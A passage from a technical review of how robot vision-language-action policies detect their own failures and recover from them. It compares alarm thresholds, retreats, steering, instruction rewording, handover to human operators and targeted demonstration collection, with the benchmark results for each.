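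The tests with π0.5 also show why an engineer shouldn't choose a threshold by detection rate alone. In an offline test across all four LIBERO suites, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 raised the share of failures caught from 80% to 96%, and false alarms from 2% to 6%. The next table gives the change in success rate on LIBERO-10, in percentage points.

| Probe threshold | Retreat of 50 steps | Retreat of 50–150 steps, until the score falls |
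|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.8 | −1.9 |
| 0.95 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| 0.99 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.995 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The more sensitive alarm made the robot perform worse when it triggered long retreats. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the retreats used up too much of the allowed time. Backtrack also leaves displaced objects where they are, and reversing past a grasp reopens the gripper, which could drop the object onto a hard floor.

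### Steering

Steering changes the actions or the instruction instead of drawing new samples. It suits a policy whose samples are all poor but which could do the task with some outside guidance.

Tan and colleagues trained a second, smaller policy with reinforcement learning to favour actions that lead to reward. When SAFE raises an alarm, their system steers the robot by blending the two policies' velocity fields, and a separate model picks the best of the resulting chunks. They tested it with π0.5 on three simulated tasks with deliberately awkward instructions. Steering all the time gave a success rate of 33.8%, and steering only after an alarm gave 42.7%. The steering method was the same in both cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that a failure alarm can be useful. However, they partly tuned the alarm settings on task success, which may have inflated the result.

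Their offline tests suggest why the timing of steering matters. Steering produced better candidates where π0's actions were far from the human demonstrator's, but worse ones where the actions were already accurate.

When a policy misreads an instruction, rewording the instruction is a more natural remedy. In the same three tasks, sampling under several rewordings and picking the best action chunk raised π0.5's success rate from 14.3% to 31.8%. Rewording can also do harm, so *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) adds a calibrated rule for when to leave the instruction unchanged. On real hardware, the rule reduced the rate of harmful steering from 61% to 2%.

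In one demonstration of VLA-TuG's steering, the probe raised an alarm before a bowl went into the wrong side of a drainer, and a nudge to the left led to success. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the steering as heuristic and leave its evaluation to future work. They also propose using the predicted type of failure to choose whether to stop, retry or hand over control. Because the top prediction is often wrong, they suggest preparing for the riskiest of the top three.

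### Handing over and collecting demonstrations

A person can help when the policy lacks knowledge or the instruction is ambiguous. But LM-X's average warning of 1.5 seconds is probably too short for someone to look up, understand the scene and take the controls, so the robot may have to reach a safe state first.

False alarms also take up people's time. In the earlier example, 1,000 rollouts produced about 137 alarms. At two minutes per alarm, an operator would spend four and a half hours on them, including more than three hours on robots that were going to succeed.

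Demonstrations are a slower remedy, and they suit epistemic uncertainty. A robot owner who collected data wherever the samples spread out could waste much of the effort on valid alternatives. In their 2026 paper, Römer and colleagues use velocity-field disagreement instead. Their method, SAVE, works in rounds:

1. Measure the disagreement between two copies of the policy on possible starting observations for each task.
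2. Choose tasks at random, favouring those with higher average disagreement.
3. Within each chosen task, ask an expert for a demonstration from the starting position with the most disagreement.
4. Train both copies on a mixture of old and new demonstrations, then measure again.

The random choice in the second step keeps one difficult task from taking the whole budget.

SAVE averaged 47% success on three real-robot tasks after 150 demonstrations. The best alternative, which used the same procedure with a different uncertainty score, reached 39%. In simulation, SAVE's lead over the best alternative was smaller, at 1.9 to 5.1 points.

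Choosing the right tasks mattered more than choosing the right starting positions. With SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, choosing tasks uniformly at random lowered performance by 11.1 points, while choosing starting positions at random lowered it by 3.4. This fits the earlier finding that disagreement predicts which tasks are hard much better than it predicts which starting positions will lead to failure.

Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a scene can look simple at the start and become difficult later, for example when the robot makes contact with an object. Disagreement measured on the first image may miss this later difficulty. Diff-DAgger collects demonstrations from later in the task, because its expert takes over when the alarm sounds.
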